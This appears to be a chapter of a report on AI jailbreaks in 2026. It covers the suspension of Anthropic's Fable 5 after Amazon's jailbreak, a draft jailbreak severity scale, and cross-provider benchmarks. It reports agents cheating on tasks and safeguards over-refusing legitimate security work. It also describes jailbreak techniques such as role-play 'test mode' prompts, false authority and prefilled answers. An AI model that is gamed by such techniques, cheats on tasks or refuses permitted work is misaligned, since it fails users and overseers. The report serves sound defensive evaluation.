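But verifying someone's identity does not establish which systems they may attack. The red team's confirmation is only a promise, so a member could still direct the agent at a system whose owner never agreed. Preventing that would require confirmation from the owner of each target. Genuine credentials do not prove good intentions either. Anthropic describes an attacker who claimed to have collected bug-bounty payments of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies the attacker had broken into and extorted.

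Attackers can also avoid identity checks by using someone else's access. An API key is a secret code that lets software use a model on a customer's account. In 2026, one politically motivated hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Activity on a stolen key appears to come from its owner, who may have passed every check, and banning the account would cut off the owner as well as the attacker. Other attackers have tried to reach restricted models through companies with trusted access.

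Both providers have responded by making stolen access harder to use. Anthropic requires programme members who use API keys to replace them at least every seven days, and Defense Access will stop allowing long-lived keys on 15 December 2026. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individual members of OpenAI's programme have needed a login tied to a physical device since 1 September.

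Vetting also burdens honest testers. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews. Independent researchers cannot apply for that tier, so safeguards may continue to block some of their legitimate work.

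## The Fable 5 suspension of June 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Claude Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of vetted partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had applied to any model, including classifiers that block many requests about hacking. Three days after the launch, the US government restricted both versions because of a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic switched them off for all users.

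### From launch to suspension

Both models came out on Tuesday 9 June. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to Anthropic says the company had told the government about the release several times beforehand and met no objection. Within two days, a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, though Anthropic's review of usage found no evidence that anyone had extracted genuinely dangerous content.

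A report from Amazon had far greater consequences. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and also sells access to its models. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 past its safeguards, getting it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Amazon called administration officials about this on the evening of 11 June, and at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

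Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call that it had 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", and was given no further details. At about 5:30 p.m., the White House sent a letter placing the models under export controls.

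The controls barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) describes them as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to the approved US organisations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

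### How serious the jailbreak was

Amazon's researchers jailbroke Fable 5 in the ordinary sense, since they got answers that Anthropic had configured it to block, and the dispute was about how much this mattered.

A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness". In this account, the company dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports that Amazon's findings convinced officials that jailbreaks giving access to the model's dangerous hacking abilities were imminent.

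Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed nothing unusual. In its own tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could demonstrate how to exploit the one flaw in the same way. The company called the behaviour a borderline case that involved only routine defensive work.

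This did not fully answer the government's concern. An administration official told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because none of them reached the level of Mythos. Anthropic was assessing what Amazon's researchers had obtained from Fable 5, while officials were considering what a better jailbreak might produce. The officials were right that a weak result does not rule out a stronger one, since a single attack shows only the minimum that attackers can achieve. But Haiku 4.5 can match the output from this attack, so it is poor evidence that the safeguards were about to fail on the most dangerous tasks.

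The design of the classifiers also makes small failures more likely than large ones. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, and it made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Suppose a classifier scored each request for danger from 0 to 100, truly harmful requests scored at least 70, and the classifier blocked everything from 40 upwards. A disguise that lowered scores by 20 points would get a 55-point request through, but a 75-point request would still score 55 and be blocked. Real disguises don't lower every score equally, but a jailbreak can similarly get past a classifier without unlocking the truly harmful requests it is mainly meant to block.

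Anthropic's comparison with other models may understate Fable 5's advantage. The company does not describe how it prompted the other models, and confirming a flaw in code known to contain one is easier than finding it in a large program.

Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and sided with Anthropic. She told Axios that the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking the model what ordinary defenders would ask, which was its intended use. She said the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Her opinion carries weight because she had seen the evidence, although Anthropic had shown it to her. Amazon said it does not share details of its discussions with governments.

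The charge that Anthropic declined to act is harder to assess. Anthropic did not withdraw the models when officials first asked, but it trained a new classifier over the following two weeks. If Anthropic's source is right about the 90-minute deadline and the lack of detail, the company had no time to repair anything on the day itself. If the official is right about hours of earlier talks, it had a little more time and probably more information.

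Some of the criticism concerned the government's methods. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the restrictions but said the case showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". The suspension was also a blunt safeguard, since it prevented misuse of the models by taking them away from everyone, including the people using them to find and repair flaws.

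### Why defenders and attackers ask the same thing

Cybersecurity is difficult to safeguard because much of it is dual use, meaning the same ability serves harmless and harmful purposes. For example, two people might give a coding agent the same file from a free, widely used program and ask it to look for security flaws. One maintains the program and wants to repair it, while the other wants to break into companies that run it. Their requests can be identical and require the same work from the agent.

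The maintainer's and the attacker's requests differ only after the agent has found a flaw, when the maintainer asks for a repair and the attacker asks for an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Even then, the difference isn't always clear, because defenders also write small demonstrations to prove that a flaw is real and to check that a repair works. An attacker can also ask the agent only to find the flaw, then write the exploit himself.

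Anthropic therefore does not try to block all security work on Fable 5. In a post published after the model's return, Anthropic divides requests into four classes:

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
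| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, installing repairs | Allow, apart from false alarms |

Looking for vulnerabilities falls into two of these classes, depending on how hard the flaw is to find. Difficulty is a sensible measure of the danger, since an attacker gains little from a flaw that any free scanner would reveal. But nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until someone has found it. The maintainer in the example therefore can't tell the agent whether his request is low-risk or high-risk, and a classifier can't determine this from the request alone. It has to estimate the risk from the context or wait for the model's answer.

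Anthropic argues that allowing most searches for flaws benefits defenders. Security professionals have long held that defenders gain more than attackers when someone finds a flaw and discloses it responsibly, and the US government has taken a similar position. The argument depends on finders reporting flaws and users installing the fixes. An attacker who finds a flaw keeps it secret and needs only one that works, while a defender has to deal with all of them. Anthropic accepts part of this objection. It aims to block automated exploit writing, because attackers can build exploits from public reports, and to block searches for very complex flaws that usually only top experts can find.

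Amazon's technique fell in the disputed middle of this classification, and the published facts fit three different descriptions of it. Moussouris saw ordinary defensive questions. Anthropic saw low-risk work that its margin should have blocked. Officials saw a restricted model finding vulnerabilities and, in one case, demonstrating an exploit.

### The repair

Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier aimed at the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the software notifies the user and passes the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

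The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gives no figure for the increase. Users had already complained at launch that Fable 5 was too restrictive, and some security professionals said it stopped them from doing ordinary defensive work. Because honest coding requests vastly outnumber attacks, even a small rise in the error rate would affect far more programmers than attackers.

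Passing blocked requests to Opus 4.8 makes these errors less disruptive, since the user usually still gets an answer. If an agent is in the middle of a long coding task, though, a weaker model does part of the work. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities from Amazon's report as Fable 5, so a user whose request the classifier blocks may still learn about them. The fallback therefore makes much more sense as a way to withhold what Fable 5 can do beyond older models than as a way to keep these findings from anyone.

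The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards before and after the repair. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". Their favourable assessment of the earlier safeguards supports Anthropic's view that the jailbreak was minor, but it comes from Anthropic's summary, which gives no success rates and does not describe the tests. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that independent tests by FAR.AI in July found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

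### What the 99% measures

The figure is the share of cases in which the classifier stops one known technique. Anthropic does not say how many cases it tried or how much they varied. It adds that in the small share of cases the classifier misses, the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

The figure does not cover other techniques. Suppose attackers use ten techniques equally often and each works half the time. Blocking 99% of the attempts that use one technique cuts its success rate to at most 1%, but the overall success rate falls only from 50% to about 45%. Attackers can then switch to the other nine.

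It also does not measure how well the classifier works against someone who changes the technique in response. Many of the DAN-style prompts that OpenAI had blocked in late 2023 worked again after simple rewriting. A trained classifier should handle rewording better than that block did, but only an adaptive test can show how much better. Attackers can also automate the rewriting. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, describes a search method published in February 2026 that scores an attack by the share of prompts that get through, then tries to raise the score. Each blocked request gives such an attacker a little information.

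The significance of the 1% of attempts that the classifier misses depends on why they get through. If the classifier's result varies by chance, an attacker may succeed by repeating the same prompt many times, but monitoring has a good chance of detecting this. If a few wordings always get through, an attacker needs to find only one and can then reuse it quietly. Anthropic would have to retrain the classifier to stop that. The published percentage could describe either situation.

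The 99% figure is still useful evidence about the problem Anthropic set out to fix, because it means that anyone who copied Amazon's technique unchanged would now nearly always fail. But the technique had unlocked only low-risk abilities, so the fix probably did more to settle the dispute with the government than to reduce the danger of cyberattacks.

### Reporting the next jailbreak

Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform where outsiders report security flaws to companies, to collect reports of possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It set up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock and promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks.

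Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that OpenAI and Anthropic both pay bug bounties for reports of jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Fable 5 programme for cyber jailbreaks does not pay researchers or require them to sign a confidentiality agreement, and it lets them publish their findings in coordination with the company.

Payment matters because finding a serious jailbreak can take many hours of skilled work. Few people will put in that much time unpaid, and someone who does find a jailbreak could sell it to criminals instead. The right to publish may be enough for academics, whose careers depend on publishing, but may appeal less to independent testers who live on bounties. A programme could offer both, but paying for every working prompt would attract many trivial reports, so the company needs a way to decide which ones matter.

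Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that companies and researchers often disagree about this. FAR.AI, which Gleave leads, tests models for many of the main developers before release. The two write that companies still dispute how severe FAR.AI's findings are, set their own timetables for fixes and do not guarantee that they will act.

### A scale for severity

Anthropic's proposed remedy is a common scale. In early July it published a draft called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, or CJS, which it had discussed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The score depends on four axes:

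- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up an expert's work, with severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output lowers the score, because the attacker has to work out which parts are correct.
- *Breadth* is the number of different targets and kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
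- *Ease of weaponisation* is how little effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack. It assumes that the attacker already has the technique, and it concerns his skill with language models, whereas capability gain concerns skill in hacking.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that took months of specialist work and that a trusted researcher has kept confidential gets 0.

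If capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0. Otherwise, the scorer adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. The scorer may raise this level, for example if no fix is likely soon or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another, but may not lower it.

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports two of Anthropic's example ratings. A public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4, and an example of a database attack already found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0. DAN's users hoped for a prompt of the CJS-4 kind, but the original DAN would probably have scored much lower, since the ChatGPT of 2022 could do little to help an expert hacker.

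To see how the axes work together, suppose a researcher spends four months developing a pretext that gets a coding agent to write exploits for several common types of web application flaws. The exploits save experts a lot of time, but a third of them fail. The pretext needs skilled wording and usually several tries. The researcher reports it privately, someone else later posts it online, and after another year free tools can write the same exploits.

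| Axis | Reported privately | Posted online | Matched by free tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Fairly high, but below 4 | Fairly high, but below 4 | 0 |
| Breadth | High | High | No longer counts |
| Ease of weaponisation | Low | Low | No longer counts |
| Discoverability | 0 | Full score | No longer counts |
| Result | Provisional level from the first three axes | Higher total, so the level may rise | CJS-0 |

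The severity of a jailbreak can change even when the model's behaviour does not. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak today would be CJS-0 because every scanner already detects the flaw.

Because the score measures a jailbreak against existing tools, a jailbreak of Fable 5 will score lower if another company releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards. The lower score is correct, since the jailbreak now gives attackers less that they could not get elsewhere, but the overall danger has increased.

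Adding the scores also lets a low score on one axis offset a high score on another. A very dangerous technique known to one trusted researcher can get the same total as a mildly useful one that everybody has, even though the first needs a careful repair before the technique leaks and the second needs a quick block. The right to raise a level helps with the worst cases, but users of the scale still have to look at the separate scores.

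Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's draft with systems that security teams have long used for software flaws. CVSS, the best known, rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit it soon, and SSVC helps an organisation decide how to respond. The draft combines severity and likelihood in one number, since its first two axes describe what an attacker gains and the other two describe how soon the attacker might use it. Jailbreak scores may also go out of date faster than scores for software flaws, because a provider can change a classifier for all its users at once.

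The draft might not have settled the argument over Amazon's finding. If Anthropic's tests are right, other models could do everything the report described, so the capability gain would be 0 and the result CJS-0. But the draft allows a higher level when the scores seem to understate the real risk, and an official who expected the technique to lead to the model's full abilities could still have asked for one. The draft does not specify who would resolve such a disagreement.

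In November the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, proposed a rating system for jailbreaks, modelled on CVSS. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the system grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which correspond closely to the first three axes of Anthropic's draft. The Forum had acknowledged in February, in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), that setting and testing thresholds for advanced cyber risks can be difficult.

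## The same tests applied to many providers in 2026

How serious a jailbreak is depends partly on what the same attacker could get from other companies' models. In 2026, several organisations ran the same attacks on models from many providers and found that well-known kinds of jailbreak still work almost every time on some current models but rarely on others.

### The cost of a reliable jailbreak

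FAR.AI measures a model's safeguards by what it costs to get past them. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes FAR.AI's tests of seven models from four companies in June and July. The requests covered chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

The team started from 67 techniques, most adapted from papers, code repositories and forums. The techniques included role-play, false claims of authority, and requests disguised in code or another language. Software combined them at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester put together another 500. None of the attacks depended on a particular request, so the team could try each one with many requests.

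The tests used 360 harmful requests, 72 for each subject. Half stated a harmful purpose openly, and the other half asked for technical details with little legitimate use. The researchers wrote many of the requests with a jailbroken copy of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They used downloadable models to rate the technical requests because commercial models often refused.

Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so each attack was first tried on eight requests per subject. If it worked on at least half, it was tried on another 24, and if it again worked on at least half, it was tried on all 72. An attack that succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak for that subject. The table gives the results for the four newest models.

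| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one subject, although the expert had not tailored them to any model. Someone with similar experience would hardly need to search for such an attack.

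The dollar figures depend on how one counts. The $58 and $278 are the cost of the random search divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. Timm and colleagues also estimate what an attacker would pay to find just one:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attacks tried before one works × attempts per attack

This attacker tests each attack on eight requests and tries only the promising ones on about 100. The estimate also allows for many of the successful attacks being near-copies of each other. The estimated cost is $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the subject, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Skipping the eight-request test raises the Gemini cost to as much as $6,200. The models ranked in the same order under every setting the team tried, so the ranking is more reliable than the prices. All the estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

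### Why biology was different

A jailbreak of Grok 4.5 that is universal in at least one subject cost $58, but the team's cost estimates list no universal jailbreak for biological weapons on any of the four models. FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, is therefore a little misleading when it says that the $58 attack drew out harmful information in every subject.

Filters may explain the difference. The researchers also sent the harmful requests without a jailbreak and recorded how often the provider's software rejected them before the model wrote anything. The table shows averages across the two kinds of request, and the estimated cost of a universal jailbreak for the two weaker models.

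| Subject | Rejected, Fable 5 | Rejected, GPT-5.6 Sol | Rejected, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Rejected, Grok 4.5 | Cost, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Cost, Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 100% | 90% | 99% | 82% | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Chemical | 100% | 1% | 1% | 39% | $307 | $102 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 100% | 11% | 0% | 6% | $393 | $136 |
| Explosives | 100% | 8% | 0% | 0% | $316 | $164 |
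| Cyber | 100% | 88% | 0% | 0% | $581 | $206 |

Google's software rejected almost every request about biological weapons and almost none of the others, and all of Gemini's universal jailbreaks were in the other subjects. This fits the pattern of companies reserving their strictest classifiers for a few subjects. Defences other than filtering incoming requests can also work. OpenAI's software let nearly all the chemical requests through to GPT-5.6 Sol, which still had no universal jailbreak, so the model's refusals or checks on its answers must have stopped the attacks. SpaceXAI's software rejected 39% of the chemical requests to Grok 4.5, but chemistry was still the cheapest subject in which to break that model.

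Ten of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks for biology on the previous version, Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, the newer model did the same or worse. A developer can apparently fix a weakness in one subject within one model generation without improving the others.

Errors by the automated judge make the biology result less certain. The judge agreed with people on 89% of 600 answers and seldom counted a failure as a success, but it missed 24% of the real jailbreaks, and 33% of those in biology. If it missed a third of every attack's successes, an attack that worked on all 72 biology requests would score 67%, below the 75% threshold. It doesn't miss that many every time, since the ten attacks on Grok 4.3 reached the threshold, but it may have missed some universal jailbreaks.

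### What it means that two models held

None of 1,500 prepared attacks was universal against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but an attack that worked on 60% of the requests in a subject would not have counted as universal. GPT-5.6 Sol also answered one of the 36 technical cyber requests without any jailbreak when the researchers asked it ten times.

The figure of $14,000 depends on the size of the test. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen attacks works, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate an attacker would need about 330 attempts on average to find an attack that works, and FAR.AI calculates what those attempts would cost. It gives the same $14,200 for every model and subject where no attack succeeded, so the figure can't show which of the two stronger models is safer. A larger test with no successes would have produced a higher figure.

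The estimate also applies only to someone who searches the way FAR.AI did. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, including the automated method that the UK AI Security Institute announced in February, though they acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the best-protected models. The leaderboard is therefore a large static test, and the retests of the 12 published defences showed how much static and adaptive results can differ.

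The comparison between the four models seems fair. The researchers first tested Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium reasoning level and the other two at their highest, which should have made the first two slightly easier to jailbreak. The older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had no universal jailbreaks either, so the result was probably not luck.

Timm and colleagues did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. In Anthropic's earlier tests, jailbreaks had made Claude Opus 4 much worse at difficult science questions, which somewhat reassured defenders. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this drop in performance disappears as models become more capable, and advise developers not to rely on it.

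### The minimum standard and the recommended defences

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the leaderboard. It lists the known attacks that a leading model should withstand and lets developers choose how to defend against them. Meeting the standard does not make a model secure, because it omits adaptive attacks and many subjects. A model that fails it can be broken by methods that other companies' products already resist.

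The report recommends five measures for reaching the standard:

- Monitor the model's reasoning, which may reveal that it is about to comply even when the final answer is in code.
- Monitor the model's internal activity with probes, as Anthropic does in its newer classifiers.
- Put independent filters on requests and answers, and have them consider the whole conversation and recognise common disguises.
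- Train the model to give the developer's and operator's instructions priority, so that a user can't redefine its role or switch off its refusals.
- Test combinations of jailbreak techniques as well as single ones.

The fourth measure addresses DAN most directly. The two companies whose models withstood the attacks had spent more than a year developing layered defences, and Timm and colleagues credit this work for the result. This is plausible, but the study did not remove individual layers to see which ones mattered.

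### Two models that anyone can download

FAR.AI found much weaker protection in two open-weight models. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May with requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused all of them when asked directly. With any of three simple attacks, it answered 98% to 100% of the requests in every subject.

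The easiest of these attacks closely resembles DAN. The attacker pretends that the model is running in an unrestricted test mode. Someone had written the prompt for the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2 and shared it on social media, and it worked unchanged on every request to the new model. Using it took about 15 minutes. Another attack, based on a fictional user with special authority, worked on 99.6% of requests and took about 45 minutes to develop.

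This is the clearest recent result for role-play prompts, and it shows that the DAN approach still works on at least one capable model. Larger tests provide less evidence about this approach. Timm and colleagues included role-play and invented characters, but they concealed the names of individual techniques in their results to avoid helping attackers. They also rewrote public prompts before using them because they expected providers to have blocked the exact wording, which DeepSeek evidently had not done.

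False pretexts can also still work on the major hosted chatbots. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes covert tests by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok first refused the testers, then gave them information that the office judged viable for planning attacks. The office ran only four tests in two scenarios, too few to show how often this happens.

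The second open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, report that it complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests. When the researchers started each of its answers with the same short text, it complied with up to 99.4%. Wei and colleagues had explained in 2023 why a model is unlikely to refuse once its answer has begun willingly. A test that used only direct requests would have rated both models almost perfect.

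A company that hosts its model can stop users from writing the beginning of its answers, but nobody can enforce that rule on people who run their own copies. They can also leave out the classifiers, and no provider can see their requests or ban them. If researchers find a weakness, the developer can release a corrected version, but the copies people have already downloaded will still have the weakness.

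Open-weight models come with refusal training, but users can remove it. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), a study of how terrorists could misuse AI, calls open-weight models "abliterated" if someone has removed their guardrails. Davies reported in December 2025 that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

Many known techniques also worked on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are closed models, so open weights do not fully explain why jailbreaks succeed. Struppek and colleagues attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's own service, where the company could have added filters or blocked a jailbreak that was already public. A provider that keeps its weights private can use more defences, but it still has to build them.

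Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model is one defence that remains after the model is downloaded. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. The removal offset only a small part of the new model's gain, perhaps because much of what a hacker needs to know is also ordinary programming knowledge.

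### How often a single attempt works

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the chance that one attempt gets past a model's safeguards. It tests whether 54 models will help with chemical and biological weapons, using both single messages and longer conversations. The company keeps its questions private so that developers can't train on them. The table shows the rates for three models released in November 2026.

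| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker asking about chemical weapons would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 50 tries on GPT-6.2 Astra and 12 on Gemini 4 Neon. One success might be a single useful answer, far less than FAR.AI's universal jailbreak. Attacks on all three models succeeded more often for biological weapons than for chemical ones, the reverse of what FAR.AI found for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5.

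Gray Swan takes many of its attacks from public competitions like the one in 2025. In the competition held from 16 to 27 November 2026, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% on GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Participants made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8% of them succeeded. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants succeeded at least once.

### Counting false refusals as well

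Neither FAR.AI's costs nor Gray Swan's rates would penalise a model that refused everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the Safety Index on 1 December, which includes harmless requests for this reason. The index combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives more weight to the refusals.

If refusing harmful requests counted twice as much as answering harmless ones, a strict model that refused 99% of harmful requests and answered 70% of harmless ones would score (2 × 99 + 70) / 3, or about 89. A more permissive model that refused 92% and answered 96% would score about 93. The permissive model would rank higher even though it answered eight times as many harmful requests. That ranking may suit a company choosing an office assistant, but not a government worried about nerve agents.

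The index has five parts, four of them based on public tests. One of these is FORTRESS, for which Scale AI publishes separate scores for harmful answers and for refusals of harmless requests. The fifth part, Artificial Analysis's own test, applies common jailbreak techniques to see whether refusals hold. The overall score mixes this with plain requests, so it does not measure resistance to jailbreaks, for which the fifth part's separate result is more relevant.

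Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, with any filters those include. It runs open-weight models on its own computers without safety classifiers, because a determined attacker could do the same. This is a sensible way to estimate the risk from misuse, but it may underrate the safety of an open-weight model in a product whose operator has added good filters.

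### Why the rankings can disagree

Two hypothetical models show how the choice of measure can reverse a ranking. On the first, one of 1,000 techniques works on 80% of requests and the other 999 never work. On the second, every technique works on 6% of requests. The first model is much safer by average success rate, at 0.08% against 6%, and people trying techniques at random would get fewer answers from it. But it is the only one with a universal jailbreak, so it would be more dangerous if the working technique became public.

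The choice of attacks matters just as much. The cloud company Ubicloud gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro 93.5 out of 100 for resistance to jailbreaks, using a public benchmark built on PAIR and GCG. Struppek and colleagues bypassed the same model's safeguards on nearly every request with a prompt from social media. Both results can be correct, since a model may resist the attacks in a well-known benchmark and still be vulnerable to others.

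*No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from major chatbots within five turns of conversation, with success rates of up to 88%. In the same month, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for this subject on the four newest models it tested. The results may differ partly because FAR.AI required success on three quarters of a fixed set of detailed requests and used only prepared messages, which could not adapt to the model's replies.

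Rankings also cover different model versions. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* put Grok 4.7 third, behind two Claude models, whereas Grok 4.5 came last in FAR.AI's test. Grok may have improved between versions. The two tests may also measure different things, because F5 combines jailbreaks with prompt injection and uses different attacks from FAR.AI. F5 sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in how companies see these risks, but that alone does not explain why Grok did well.

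For someone choosing a model, agreement between tests is more informative than a model's exact rank in any one test. OpenAI's recent models did well in both FAR.AI's and Gray Swan's tests, which used different attacks and definitions of success. Google's models did worse than OpenAI's in both, although FAR.AI and Gray Swan tested different generations of each company's models.

### How far the tests cover agents

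These comparisons mostly measure what a model writes in a chat. Timm and colleagues sent their attacks as ordinary messages and did not connect the models to any agent software. The first version of the Safety Index leaves out malicious tool calls, which Artificial Analysis plans to add. Models have often refused a request in chat but carried it out when given tools, so a good result in either test is weak evidence that a model will refuse harmful requests as an agent.

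Gray Swan tests agents, but mainly for problems other than jailbreaks. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, with rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Another measures indirect prompt injection. Neither shows whether a user could talk the agent into doing something harmful. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences in how models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst, but the same caution applies to its results.

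F5 publishes a separate score for resistance in multi-step agent tasks, so readers can at least compare it with F5's score for simpler attacks. Government testers at CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute examined harmful agent work more directly. Their evaluation, published by NIST, found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits as an agent. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. Its limited skill held it back more than its safeguards did, but Moonshot's own figures suggest that Kimi K3's successor is far more skilled.
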